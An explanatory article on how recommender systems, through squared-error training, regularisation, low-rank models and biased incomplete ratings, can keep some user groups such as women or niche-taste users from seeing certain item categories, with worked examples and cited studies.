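# Unequal exposure in recommendation: how accurate predictions can keep some user groups from encountering some kinds of items

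## How a recommender decides what each person sees

A recommender predicts how much each user would like each item and shows that user the items with the highest predictions. Netflix uses one for films, Amazon uses one for products, and researchers have built them for university courses. A catalogue usually holds far more items than anyone could look through, so the recommender largely determines what a person sees. Unequal exposure arises when it regularly shows one group of users a kind of item that it hardly ever shows another group.

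Suppose that female students at a university have given high ratings to literature courses and low ones to science, and that the university trains a recommender on those ratings. For almost every woman, it correctly predicts a low score for physics. Each student's page has room for only ten courses, and for nearly every woman, ten other courses have higher predicted scores than physics. As a result, women hardly ever see a science course while men see several, even though the predictions are accurate. Cho, Choi and Suh (2022) use a similar scenario in *Equal Experience in Recommender Systems* and warn that it may amplify the existing gender gap in science and engineering.

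The scenario is hypothetical, and a real system may not follow the stereotype. *From Interests to Insights* (2024) describes a bias test of a course recommender built on a language model. The system suggested a highly technical mathematics course more often when the query mentioned a woman (in about nine queries out of ten), and a more conceptual course on AI more often when it mentioned a man.

### From a table of ratings to a score

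A recommender usually starts with a table that has one row per user and one column per item. A filled cell holds a rating or a record of behaviour, such as a purchase or a play. Most cells are empty because any one person has rated only a small part of the catalogue, and the recommender estimates the missing values.

Collaborative filtering makes these estimates for one user from the recorded behaviour of others. If a student liked course A, and many others who liked A also liked B, the method predicts that the student will rate B highly. It needs no description of the courses or the students, which Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, count as a major part of its appeal. However, it has no data from which to make predictions for a new user or a new item. Yao and Huang (2017) point out in *Beyond Parity* that collaborative filtering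 also infers hidden attributes of users from their behaviour. This matters for user groups, meaning users who share an attribute such as gender or a kind of taste, because a recommender can reproduce a gender pattern without being given users' gender.

Matrix factorisation is the form of collaborative filtering behind most of the theory in this field. It gives every user *u* and every item *i* a short list of numbers, a vector, and predicts the rating as

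r̂ᵤᵢ = μ + bᵤ + bᵢ + pᵤ · qᵢ

Here μ is the average of all ratings, bᵤ is how far the user tends to rate above or below that average, and bᵢ is how far the item's ratings tend to be above or below it. Koren and colleagues give the example of a user called Joe and the film *Titanic*. The average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more, and Joe tends to give 0.3 less, so the first estimate is 3.9. The last term, the product of the user vector pᵤ and the item vector qᵢ, adjusts this estimate for how well the film matches Joe's tastes. If Joe's vector were (0.8, −0.5) and the film's were (0.5, 0.4), the product would be 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and the prediction would rise to 4.1. Real models use more dimensions, typically 20 to 100. Only some of these have a recognisable meaning, such as whether a film is serious or escapist.

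Nobody writes these numbers by hand. Training finds the values that minimise, over all known ratings,

Σ [ (rᵤᵢ − r̂ᵤᵢ)² + λ (‖pᵤ‖² + ‖qᵢ‖² + bᵤ² + bᵢ²) ]

The first part is the squared gap between the actual and the predicted rating. The second part penalises large values, and λ sets how heavily. Without this penalty, the model would fit chance variation in the few known ratings and predict new ones badly. The penalty also helps pull predictions towards an average, an effect called shrinkage. A common way to find the minimum is to go through the ratings one at a time, compute the error on each, and adjust the two vectors slightly to reduce it. Yao and Huang minimise nearly the same quantity, but they average the squared errors and don't penalise the bias terms.

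Large services have since moved well beyond this design. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix ranker built on a language model, which takes a member's viewing history as text input. In a large live test, it did better than the existing system, which relies on thousands of hand-made features. It is trained to give high scores to titles that members went on to watch at length or rate highly, rather than to minimise squared error. *TGR* (2026) reports a similar shift elsewhere in industry, where generative models are replacing existing pipelines one stage at a time while the old safety and business filters stay in place. Results derived from the squared-error formula therefore don't automatically apply to these newer systems. Like the earlier design, though, GenRec learns from past behaviour, scores every title in the catalogue and sorts the titles by score.

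### Measuring accuracy, and the usual test data

Three accuracy measures recur. RMSE, the root mean squared error, is the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings. Precision at K is the share of the top K items in the list that the user likes. NDCG, normalised discounted cumulative gain, adds up the relevance of the listed items, giving less weight to lower positions, and divides the sum by the total for the best possible order. None of them depends on an item's category, such as its film genre or school subject. Ten romances that a viewer likes score the same as ten films they like from ten different genres.

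Most of the experiments use one of two public datasets. One is the *MovieLens 1M Dataset* (2003) from GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota. It holds 1,000,209 ratings of about 3,900 films, on a five-star scale, by 6,040 people who joined the MovieLens site in 2000. According to GroupLens, each person rated at least 20 films and volunteered their gender and age, which were not checked. About 4 per cent of the possible pairings of a person and a film have a rating. Cho and colleagues obtained an RMSE of 0.854 stars on this dataset with plain matrix factorisation.

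The other dataset, Last.fm 360K, is larger and much sparser. Celma (2010) collected it from the music site Last.fm. It covers 359,347 users and has 17,559,530 lines, each giving a user, an artist and a play count. It also includes gender, age and country where users supplied them. Cho and colleagues report that 0.02 per cent of possible user-artist pairs have data. Because the dataset has play counts instead of ratings, they recoded a count above the average as a like and anything else as a dislike. They had to get musical genres separately, and found them for 5,706 of about 294,000 artists.

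Yao and Huang chose five MovieLens genres in which women and men behave differently:

| Genre | Ratings per woman | Ratings per man | Average from women | Average from men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 54.79 | 36.97 | 3.64 | 3.55 |
| Musical | 15.04 | 10.83 | 3.79 | 3.58 |
| Action | 52.00 | 82.97 | 3.45 | 3.45 |
| Science fiction | 31.19 | 50.46 | 3.42 | 3.44 |
| Crime | 17.45 | 23.90 | 3.65 | 3.68 |

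The groups differ much more in how often they rate a genre than in how highly they rate it. Women and men give action films the same average rating, but the average man rates about 60 per cent more of them. These averages cover only films that people chose to watch and rate, so they are weak evidence of how much women who avoid action films would have liked them.

### From scores to exposure

A recommender uses predicted scores to decide whether or not to show each item to a user. Cho and colleagues mostly use a threshold, counting an item as recommended if its predicted score is at or above a fixed value. Services more often use a top-K list, which contains the K items with the highest predicted scores.

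A small difference in predicted scores can greatly change how often a group sees an item. Suppose that a course needs a predicted score of 4.0 stars to be recommended, and that each group's predictions for science courses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the mean is 3.5 for men and 3.0 for women, about 16 per cent of the men's science predictions reach the cutoff, compared with about 2.3 per cent of the women's, a sevenfold difference. If the women's mean were another half star lower, only about one in 750 of their science predictions would reach it. In a top-K list, the cutoff also depends on the scores of the other courses. If the list holds ten courses, a student with a predicted 4.2 for physics will not see it when ten others have a predicted 4.3.

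An item's position in the list also matters, because many people never look far down. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) defines the position bias of a place in the list as the fraction of users who examine it, and an item's exposure as the expected attention it receives across the places it may occupy. Exposure is therefore the chance that a user is shown an item, which depends on whether the item makes the list and on its position there.

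*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) gives an example with six job applicants. Three men have relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 for an employer, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts the men in the first three places. If attention falls off as 1/log₂(1 + position), the men receive an average weight of 0.71 and the women 0.39, although their average relevance differs by 0.03. Singh and Joachims describe this as 30 per cent less exposure, which is close to the absolute difference of 0.32, but the women's exposure is about 45 per cent lower than the men's. If the page showed only three applicants, the women would get no exposure. The same arithmetic applies when the items are courses and the question is what the reader of the list sees, although Singh and Joachims were concerned with fairness to the people being ranked.

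Figures like these depend on an assumption about how people browse. Under the logarithmic rule, the tenth place gets 29 per cent as much attention as the first. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) lists other browsing models. In one, attention shrinks by a constant factor at each step, and with a factor of 0.8 the tenth place gets 13 per cent as much attention as the first. Using precision at K amounts to assuming that the user picks at random from the first K places and ignores the rest.

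Many systems also select items in two stages. The first model uses little compute to retrieve a pool of candidates from the full catalogue, and the second uses more compute to rank them. An item left out of the pool is not shown to the user, however highly the second model would have scored it.

Exposure differs from availability. The physics course may be in the catalogue, open to every student and easy to search for by name, even though the recommender never shows it to women. Exposure also differs from consumption, meaning what people go on to watch, buy or enrol in, because users typically take up only a few of the items on a list. If no women enrol in the physics course, they may have seen it and passed over it, or they may never have seen it. Neither MovieLens 1M nor Last.fm 360K records what the site displayed, so researchers who use these datasets have to compute exposure from the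 lists that a trained recommender would produce.

### Three ways for a group to miss a category

The same empty space on the page can have quite different causes, and they call for different remedies.

In the first case, the predictions are good on average but too low for one group. Suppose a recommender predicts 1,000 ratings of science courses, 900 from men and 100 from women. If it is off by 0.1 stars for every man and predicts a full star too low for every woman, the overall RMSE is only 0.33. Yao and Huang expect such errors wherever one group dominates the data, and they cite computer science in the United States, where women earned 18 per cent of bachelor's degrees in 2010. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) proves an extreme version for a simplified population with a majority and a minority taste. Under certain conditions, the recommender gives every majority user their true top K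 items, but it estimates zero for every item for minority users and gives them popular items they do not like.

In the second case the predictions match the group's average but are wrong for the individuals in it. Yao and Huang simulate a student body in which 40 per cent are women who do not enjoy science and technology and 10 per cent are women who do. The first type likes such a course with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.8, so the average over all women is 0.32. A recommender that predicted 0.32 for every woman would have no error for women as a group, but its prediction would be somewhat too high for four women in five and far too low for the fifth. With a threshold of 0.5, no woman would see a science course, including those who would probably have enjoyed it. The simulated recommender is not given a student's type and has to infer it from her other ratings.

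In the third case, the predictions are right for nearly everyone in the group, but these people are still never shown the category, and better predictions would not change that. The opening example is a case of this kind, and Cho and colleagues describe an extreme version of it. If every woman's true rating for science is close to zero, an accurate recommender predicts ratings close to zero for all of them and recommends science to almost none.

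The third case does not require so strong a dislike either. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) describes a viewer who watches romance 70 per cent of the time and action 30 per cent. In the paper's model, the viewer wants one genre or the other on a given occasion, and the recommender has the exact probabilities. Every romance on the list then has a higher expected value than every action film, so the list with the highest total expected value is all romance, and on three occasions in ten it contains nothing the viewer wants. The result changes if the viewer will watch only one film and the aim is to make the best film on the list as good as possible. An eighth romance then adds less than a first action film, and under the paper's assumptions about how much films vary in quality, the best long list is about 70 per cent romance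 and 30 per cent action. Both calculations use the same information about the viewer, but the first leaves out action films because it values the list as if the viewer would watch everything on it.

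## How minimising average error lowers scores for items a minority prefers

Training a recommender to minimise squared error can lower its scores for items that a small group likes, even when the ratings are complete and correct. The single prediction that minimises squared error for an item is its average rating across all users, so a large group outweighs a small one. Regularisation, which penalises large parameter values, adds to this by pulling estimates based on few ratings towards an average. Finally, a model with a limited number of dimensions leaves out the tastes that explain the least variation in the ratings.

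### The average as the best guess

Suppose that 10 per cent of a service's users share a particular taste. Nine in ten of them like a certain film, but only one in ten of the other users does. Write x = 1 for a user who likes the film and x = 0 for one who does not. If the recommender makes the same prediction c for everybody, its mean squared error is

mean of (x − c)² = variance of x + (mean of x − c)²

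The variance does not depend on c, so the error is smallest when c equals the mean, which here is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. That is close to the majority's probability of liking the film, 0.1, but far below the group's, 0.9. A second film that 20 per cent of every group likes would score 0.20 and rank above the first for everybody, including members of the group, who are four and a half times as likely to enjoy the first.

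Predicting 0.9 for the group and 0.1 for the others would cut the RMSE from 0.38 to 0.30. Collaborative filtering can do this because it gives different users different predictions. In matrix factorisation, that difference must come from the product of the user and item vectors, so the minority's scores depend on how much the penalty and the limit on dimensions reduce that product.

### Shrinkage where ratings are few

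Suppose that n people have rated an item, and that their ratings average d stars above what the model would otherwise predict. Training picks the item's bias term b to minimise

Σ (dⱼ − b)² + λb²

where dⱼ is the gap for rater j. The minimum is at b = d × n/(n + λ). With λ = 10, the factor n/(n + λ) is 0.99 for an item with 1,000 ratings and 0.5 for an item with 10. If the average rating is 3.5 stars and both items' raters score them a full star higher, the model predicts 4.49 for the first item and 4.00 for the second. The people who know the two items like them equally, but the first is much more likely to reach a top-K list. Shrinkage also raises the scores of rarely rated items that their raters disliked. This does little for their exposure, because only the highest scores make the list.

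The factor n/(n + λ) applies when the penalty is added once per item, and it shrinks the bias terms of rarely rated items more than those of others. The formula of Koren and colleagues adds the penalty once per rating, so the penalty's weight grows with n and every item's bias term shrinks by the same factor, 1/(1 + λ).

Item vectors shrink too, and Loveland, Ju and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *On the Role of Weight Decay in Collaborative Filtering*. They trained factorisation models on MovieLens 1M and three other datasets with penalties of different strengths, and computed ranking accuracy separately for popular and unpopular items. A stronger penalty raised accuracy on popular items and lowered it on unpopular ones. This happened because each training step fits only the items in a small batch of ratings, while the penalty shortens all the vectors. Items that appear in few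 batches therefore end up with short vectors and scores close to zero. Vector length closely followed popularity under a moderate penalty, but the link was weak when there was no penalty.

However, some of the training objectives that Loveland and colleagues tested lost so much accuracy without the penalty that a simpler objective overtook them.

### Tastes that a low-rank model leaves out

Matrix factorisation limits the number of dimensions, so it produces a low-rank approximation, a copy of the ratings table built from a few patterns. This copy can leave out some of the information in the original. Suppose that, of 100 users, 90 like the same 90 items and the other 10 like the remaining 10 items. The ratings table is complete, with a 1 wherever a user likes an item and a 0 everywhere else.

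A standard method, the singular value decomposition, splits any table into patterns. Each pattern has a weight for every user, a weight for every item, and a number called the singular value that measures the pattern's size. A pattern's contribution to a cell is the user's weight times the item's weight times the singular value, and adding up the contributions of all the patterns restores the table. By convention, the squared user weights within each pattern add up to 1, as do the squared item weights.

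The example has two patterns. In the majority's pattern, each of the 90 users and 90 items has a weight of 1/√90 and the singular value is 90, so every cell of the block equals 90 × 1/√90 × 1/√90 = 1. In the minority's pattern, the weights are 1/√10 and the singular value is 10.

Leaving out a pattern adds the square of its singular value to the total squared error. That is 8,100 for the majority's pattern and 100 for the minority's, so a model with room for one pattern keeps the majority's. A total squared error of 100 spread over 10,000 cells gives an RMSE of √0.01 = 0.1. Every prediction for the 90 majority users is exactly right. For the ten minority users, the model predicts zero for every item, including the ones they like, so it has no basis for ranking items for them.

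A small group is easier to keep in the model if its members rate many items. A block of ones with *a* users and *b* items has a singular value of √(*ab*), so ten people who all liked the same 40 items, which nobody else liked, would have a singular value of 20, compared with 10 if they shared only ten such items.

Many models use a penalty instead of, or as well as, a strict limit on the number of patterns. Researchers often penalise a table's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, because finding the table with the fewest patterns is usually too hard to compute. When the table is complete, minimising half the total squared error plus τ times the nuclear norm subtracts τ from every singular value and drops any pattern whose value would fall to zero or below. With τ = 5, the majority's singular value falls from 90 to 85 and the minority's from 10 to 5. The majority's scores are then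 85/90, or about 0.94, and the minority's are 5/10, or 0.5.

| Model | Majority's score for its own items | Minority's score for its own items | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patterns, no penalty | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One pattern, no penalty | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear-norm penalty of 5 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Nuclear-norm penalty of 10 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.14 |

The ordinary penalty on user and item vectors has the same effect. To build a pattern of size s, the model multiplies a set of user numbers of overall length a by a set of item numbers of overall length b, where ab = s. The smallest possible value of (a² + b²)/2 is s, reached when both lengths equal √s. Adding these minimum values over all the patterns gives the nuclear norm. In a model without bias terms whose vectors have enough dimensions, a factorisation penalty of λ = 5, counted once per user and once per item, therefore produces the same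 predictions as the nuclear-norm penalty of 5.

Halving the minority's scores does not change the order of their lists in this example, because all their other scores are zero. It would matter if the service recommended only items that scored at least 0.6, and it also matters for people with mixed tastes. If we add one user whose true ratings are 1.0 for the ten niche items and 0.7 for the 90 popular ones, the model with a penalty of 5 predicts about 0.53 for the niche items and 0.66 for the popular ones. A list of ten would contain only popular items, although this user prefers every niche item to every popular one.

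### How far the example generalises

The theorem in the 2026 version of *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* generalises this example, showing that the recommender leaves minority users with popular items they do not like. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata assume that users and items each divide into a majority and a minority part, and that neither group likes any of the other's items. They also assume a gap in the singular values, so that the weakest pattern within the majority is stronger than the strongest within the minority. The theorem applies when the recommender keeps only patterns above a cutoff inside that gap. An appendix extends the analysis to groups whose tastes partly overlap.

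The gap is a demanding condition because it requires the majority to agree among themselves. Suppose the 90 majority users were instead thirty groups of three, each with its own three favourite items. Each group would have a singular value of 3. The ten minority users would then have the strongest pattern in the table, and a low-rank model would keep it first.

The paper's majority-minority proposition applies when a recommender fills in an incomplete table of ratings using as few patterns as the known ratings allow. If the known ratings include no case of a minority user liking a minority item, the simplest completed table, the one with the most zeros, predicts zero for those items for every user. In some of the paper's examples, this can happen with only 2 of 100 ratings missing. Other completed tables may use equally few patterns, so this outcome is possible but not certain.

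Real listening data show a similar ordering by popularity. In *When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative*, Liu, Baek and Eliassi-Rad (2023) applied principal component analysis to data on 1,867 Last.fm users and 1,529 artists, a much smaller dataset than Last.fm 360K. In their set-up, this amounts to keeping the patterns with the largest singular values. Halving the error took an average of 78 patterns for the most popular tenth of artists and 455 for the least popular tenth. The error for one artist, Claudia Leitte, did not fall below 20 per cent of its starting value until the model had more than 1,000 patterns.

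The usual 20 to 100 dimensions are roughly enough for popular artists but far too few for less popular ones. Choosing the number of dimensions by accuracy would not help the less popular artists, because recommendation quality peaked at about 32 dimensions in most of the tests.

Liu and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't depend on there being a minority group. Their model lets the number of users grow while capping the number of fans each unpopular item has. If the recommender keeps as many patterns as there are popular items, its prediction for every unpopular item approaches zero for all users, including the item's fans.

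The same theorem also shows a problem for popular items. Each leading pattern can end up describing a single popular artist, so the predicted score for that artist only repeats whether the user already listens to them. The model then reproduces the data well but cannot predict who else might enjoy the music.

### Popularity as the largest pattern

The largest pattern in a recommender's predictions closely matches item popularity. In *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained matrix factorisation and two neural models on three datasets and decomposed the predicted scores into patterns. They then compared each item's weight in the largest pattern with its number of interactions. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are exactly proportional, was above 0.98 in every case.

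Cosine similarity is not sensitive to what happens to niche items. In the 90/10 example it is 0.999, even though the largest pattern gives the minority's items a weight of zero.

Lin and colleagues assume that popularity follows a power law and prove that the match becomes exact as interactions concentrate on fewer items. *Popularity Bias Alignment Estimates* (2025) drops that assumption and gives conditions for the match that researchers can check on their own data. In *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) find a similar structure in the item vectors. The vectors line up along one direction, and an item's position along it correlates with its popularity at 0.99.

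When a model drops or underestimates the smaller patterns, popularity has more influence on the ranking. On data from Douban, a Chinese review site, the most popular 20 per cent of items had 86.3 per cent of the interactions, but matrix factorisation gave them more than 99.7 per cent of the recommendation slots. The most popular 0.6 per cent filled more than 63 per cent of the slots.

Lin and colleagues identify two causes of this amplification. The first is the low number of dimensions. On MovieLens data, shorter vectors produced lists more dominated by popular items. The second is that patterns grow at different speeds during training. The largest pattern grows quickly at the start, while many of the others are still growing when training stops. Popular items therefore dominate most in the early stages, and stopping early to save computing time has an effect similar to cutting dimensions.

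Both this experiment and the Last.fm one treat an empty cell as a zero, so an item with few users automatically has a low average. Models fitted only to known ratings can behave differently. *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues, 2019) found no clear relation on MovieLens 1M between a film's number of ratings and how often matrix factorisation with bias terms recommended it, although a small number of films received most of the recommendations.

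### The case for shrinkage

Designers use shrinkage because it makes predictions more accurate on average. Suppose that individual ratings scatter around an item's true mean with a standard deviation of one star, and that the true means of different items vary around the overall average with a variance of 0.1 (a standard deviation of about a third of a star). With ten ratings, the plain average has an expected squared error of 0.1. Shrinkage with λ = 10 moves each estimate halfway to the overall average, which cuts the expected squared error to 0.05.

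Without shrinkage, items could also reach a top-K list by luck. Among 1,000 items of exactly average quality with ten ratings each, the luckiest would have a mean rating about one star too high and would rank as high as an item that really was one star better.

But in the same example, shrinkage reduces the expected error only for items whose true mean is within about 0.55 stars of the overall average, and increases it for items further away. If an item is truly one star better than average, its expected squared error rises from 0.1 to 0.275. Items that a small group loves and few others have rated are likely to be among those with increased error. Ten ratings alone are not enough to distinguish high averages that are real from those due to chance, so the recommender lowers them all.

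A similar argument supports keeping the number of patterns low. In the noise-free 90/10 example, adding a second pattern would make predictions for the minority perfect without making anyone else's worse. But if every cell also contained random error with a standard deviation of 1, the noise alone would produce patterns with singular values of up to about 20. The majority's pattern, at 90, would still stand out clearly, but the minority's, at 10, would not. A model with enough dimensions to include patterns as small as the minority's would mostly be fitting noise.

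In *Adaptive Matrix Completion for the Users and the Items in Tail*, Sharma and Karypis (2019) found this trade-off in real ratings. As they added dimensions, the error fell for the quarter of items with the most ratings and rose for the quarter with the fewest. They attribute the rise to overfitting, because an item with few ratings has too little information to estimate many numbers. Together with the MovieLens result of Lin and colleagues, this suggests that extra dimensions give rarely rated items more exposure but make the predictions for them less reliable.

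Popularity can also be informative, because a film that many people choose may well be good. When Lin and colleagues penalised the largest pattern more and more heavily, accuracy first rose and then fell. The most accurate model therefore relied on popularity less than the standard model did, but still used it.

### Larger and neural models

Research from 2025 and 2026 gives little sign that increasing model size alone solves the problem, though one might expect larger models to have more room for minority tastes. In *Understanding Embedding Scaling in Collaborative Filtering*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2025) lengthened the embedding vectors in four kinds of model on ten datasets. In one of the two patterns they found, accuracy rose, fell, rose again and then fell as the vectors grew longer.

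Generative recommenders give each item a short code and produce the code of the next recommendation one symbol at a time, much as a language model produces text. Yin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested three of them in *Echoes in Filter Bubble* and found that the most popular 20 per cent of items filled more than 97 per cent of the recommendation lists. Those items also attract most of the interactions, so this figure alone does not prove that the recommenders amplify popularity. The hit rate, which is how often the item a user went on to choose was among the top ten recommendations, is stronger evidence. In one model it was 45 times as high for popular items as for the rest. Enlarging that model from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters did not reduce the bias.

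Yin and colleagues trace the effect to the training objective. At each step, training raises the probability of the correct symbol and lowers the probability of the others, rather than minimising squared error. Symbols that occur mainly in the codes of rare items are almost never the correct ones, so training keeps lowering their probability. The disadvantage multiplies along the code. If a popular item's odds are 1.5 times what they should be at each of three steps, its overall odds are 3.4 times what they should be. *Bringing Reasoning to Generative Recommendation Through the Lens of Cascaded Ranking* (2026) reports an average amplification of 246 per cent for the most popular group of symbols, with a stronger effect on later symbols than on the first.

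Generative recommenders can also lose rare items while searching for the best codes. They usually keep only the most probable partial codes at each step, and *ReSID* (2026) points out that this discards rare items before their codes are complete. Netflix's GenRec avoids this problem by scoring every title in the catalogue.

The evidence on popularity bias in general-purpose language models is mixed. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that off-the-shelf models often favour popular items less than traditional recommenders do, but can also amplify the bias. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025), a benchmark that compares the share of less popular items in a model's right and wrong answers, finds that the bias persists.

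A language model trained on a service's own data can show this effect strongly. For *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova and her co-authors trained a small model on the histories of 85,238 readers from the book site Goodreads. The model had to pick the two books a reader had shelved from a set of four. It got at least one right for 98.8 per cent of the test readers, compared with 83 per cent for random picks. But when readers of less popular books had popular alternatives among the four, it almost always picked the popular ones. The paper follows ten authors whose books the model rarely recommended correctly against more popular ones. The model picked their books for 7 to 58 per cent of the test readers who had shelved them, compared with 50 per cent for random picks. Each of these percentages comes from only 10 to 26 readers, but most are well below chance.

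### Niche tastes and small groups

Early research on popularity bias focused on the items that recommenders neglected. In 2019, Abdollahpouri and colleagues studied which users it affected. They defined popular films as the 20 per cent with the most ratings in MovieLens 1M, and ranked users by the share of popular films among those they had rated. Less popular films made up more than half of the ratings of the bottom fifth, the niche users, while popular films made up more than 85 per cent for the top fifth, the blockbuster users. All four personalised methods they tested recommended a larger share of popular films to each group than its users had rated, and niche users' recommendations differed most from their rating histories. SVD++, a variant of matrix factorisation, came closest to matching users' own mix of popular and less popular films.

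Their measure somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because it divides the increase in average popularity by the average popularity of the films the group has already rated. Suppose everyone receives the same list, whose films have an average popularity of 0.3. A group whose own films average 0.1 shows an increase of 200 per cent, and a group whose films average 0.2 shows an increase of 50 per cent. Niche users would therefore look worst served even if the lists were identical. In one sense they would be, since the list is further from what they usually choose.

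A lack of ratings cannot explain the niche users' results, since on average they had rated more films than the other groups. This is partly because anyone who rates very many films runs out of popular ones. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) confirms that some niche users are extremely active, and finds that their data are especially useful for improving recommendations, both for other niche users and for people with mainstream tastes. Keeping a minority's pattern in the model therefore does not always make recommendations worse for the majority.

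However, an unpopular item may belong to a popular category, so users with niche tastes in items may have ordinary tastes in categories. Someone who watches obscure comedies is an example. Mansoury, Duijvestijn and Mourabet (2023), in *Potential Factors Leading to Popularity Unfairness in Recommender Systems*, grouped the MovieLens users once by the popularity of the films they rated and once by the popularity of the genres. Only about 23 per cent of the users with a taste for unpopular films were also in the group with a taste for unpopular genres, and about 25 per cent were in the group that favoured the most popular genres. The popularity bias that niche users faced in the first grouping disappeared in the second. A recommender can thus heavily favour popular films without treating fans of different genres very differently, so evidence of popularity bias does not establish that a user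 group is missing an item category.

If a group makes up a tenth of users, and 90 per cent of the group and 10 per cent of everyone else like a film, then 18 per cent of all users like it. A film that 18 per cent of every group likes is equally popular, so a correction based on popularity alone would raise both films' scores by the same amount for everyone. To show the first film to the people who would enjoy it, the recommender has to keep the pattern that distinguishes those people from other users.

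## How incomplete ratings and repeated retraining widen the gap

The 90/10 example used a complete table of ratings. Real tables are incomplete, and whether a user has rated an item depends partly on what the user likes and partly on what the recommender has shown them. When a service retrains on ratings that its own recommendations helped produce, a small shortage of ratings from one group can persist or grow.

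### Population imbalance and observation bias

Yao and Huang distinguish two ways data can under-represent some users. Population imbalance means that some types of users appear in the data more often than others. Observation bias means that some types of users are more likely than others to rate certain types of items. Cho and colleagues cite them for the term population imbalance but use it to describe groups whose true preferences differ, as when women on average like science courses less than men do.

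Yao and Huang tested both kinds of bias on the simulated student body described earlier, with 400 students and 300 courses. Some courses appeal to most women, some to most men, and the rest are in science and technology. The table gives the chance that each type of student likes a course and the chance that the student rates it in the biased version of the data.

| Type of student | Share of students | Likes women's courses | Likes science | Likes men's courses | Rates women's courses | Rates science | Rates men's courses |
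|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women who do not enjoy science | 40% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Women who enjoy science | 10% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Men who enjoy science | 40% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Men who do not enjoy science | 10% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

In the unbiased version, each type makes up a quarter of the students, and everyone rates any course with probability 0.4. Women are half of the students in both versions, but the balance of types differs, and the share of women who enjoy science drops from a half to a fifth in the other version. This change in types also lowers women's average chance of liking a science course from 0.50 to 0.32 and raises men's to 0.68. In this simulation, population imbalance in Yao and Huang's sense therefore also produces population imbalance in Cho and colleagues' sense.

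Yao and Huang trained matrix factorisation on all four combinations and compared its predictions with the students' true expected ratings. The overall error and four measures of unequal error between women and men were all lowest with neither bias, higher with biased observations, higher still with unequal types, and highest with both. With both biases, the average errors for women and men differed by about 0.65 per course, on a scale from −1 for dislike to +1 for like.

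Every rating in the simulation, including those for physics, matched the student's real opinion, but the model still served one gender worse than the other. Checking the ratings for honesty would therefore not have revealed the problem.

However, about five-sixths of the 0.65 gap came from predictions that were too high for one gender, and Yao and Huang do not break the figure down by type of course, so the simulation does not show that the model underrated science for women. The rating probabilities suggest one reason for overestimates. Women who enjoy science rate twice as many science courses as women who do not, so women appear to like 40 per cent of science courses in the recorded ratings, when the true figure is 32 per cent. For men, the recorded figure is 62 per cent and the true figure is 68 per cent. In this case, observation bias made the two genders' tastes for science look more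 alike than they were.

### What a missing rating means

Most collaborative filtering methods assume that ratings are missing at random. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, give the formal condition. If X is the complete table of ratings and R records which cells have one, then

P(R | X) = P(R | X_observed)

Ratings are "missing at random" if the chance of this pattern of gaps depends at most on the ratings we can see. A model can then ignore the gaps without biasing its estimates. If people tend not to rate songs they feel indifferent about, for example, the data are "not missing at random".

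In 2006, Marlin and colleagues used Yahoo's LaunchCast radio service to test whether the ratings people choose to give are representative. They analysed ratings from 5,400 listeners who already had at least ten ratings on the service and who each rated ten more songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs than for songs that listeners had chosen to rate. About 65 per cent said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. Ninety-four per cent said they "very often" rated songs they loved, compared with 78 per cent for songs they hated and 37 per cent for songs they felt neutral about. When a listener had rated the same song both by choice and as part of the random set, the two ratings mostly agreed, so the difference came from which songs people rated. Part of that difference arose because LaunchCast already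 played songs to suit each listener.

A model's errors depend on how it treats empty cells. Suppose 100 women and 100 men use a course site, and half of each group would enjoy physics. The site has shown its physics course to 80 men and 10 women, and 40 men and 5 women have enrolled. A model that treats empty cells as zeros would estimate that 40 per cent of men and 5 per cent of women want physics, because it counts the 90 women who never saw the course as having declined it.

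Now suppose that all 90 people who saw the course had rated how much it appealed to them. A model fitted only to these ratings would avoid the mistake, since half of the raters in each group liked the course. But it would have eight times as many ratings from men. If it estimated each group's opinion separately, a penalty of λ = 10 would pull both estimates towards the average, keeping 89 per cent of the men's difference from it but only 50 per cent of the women's. A course that both groups liked equally, and more than average, would then get a lower score for women. The model may also overrate courses that nobody has tried, because people mostly try what they expect to like.

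Standard accuracy tests can miss all of this. Researchers usually hide some of the recorded ratings and check how well the model predicts them, but the hidden ratings have the same gaps as the rest.

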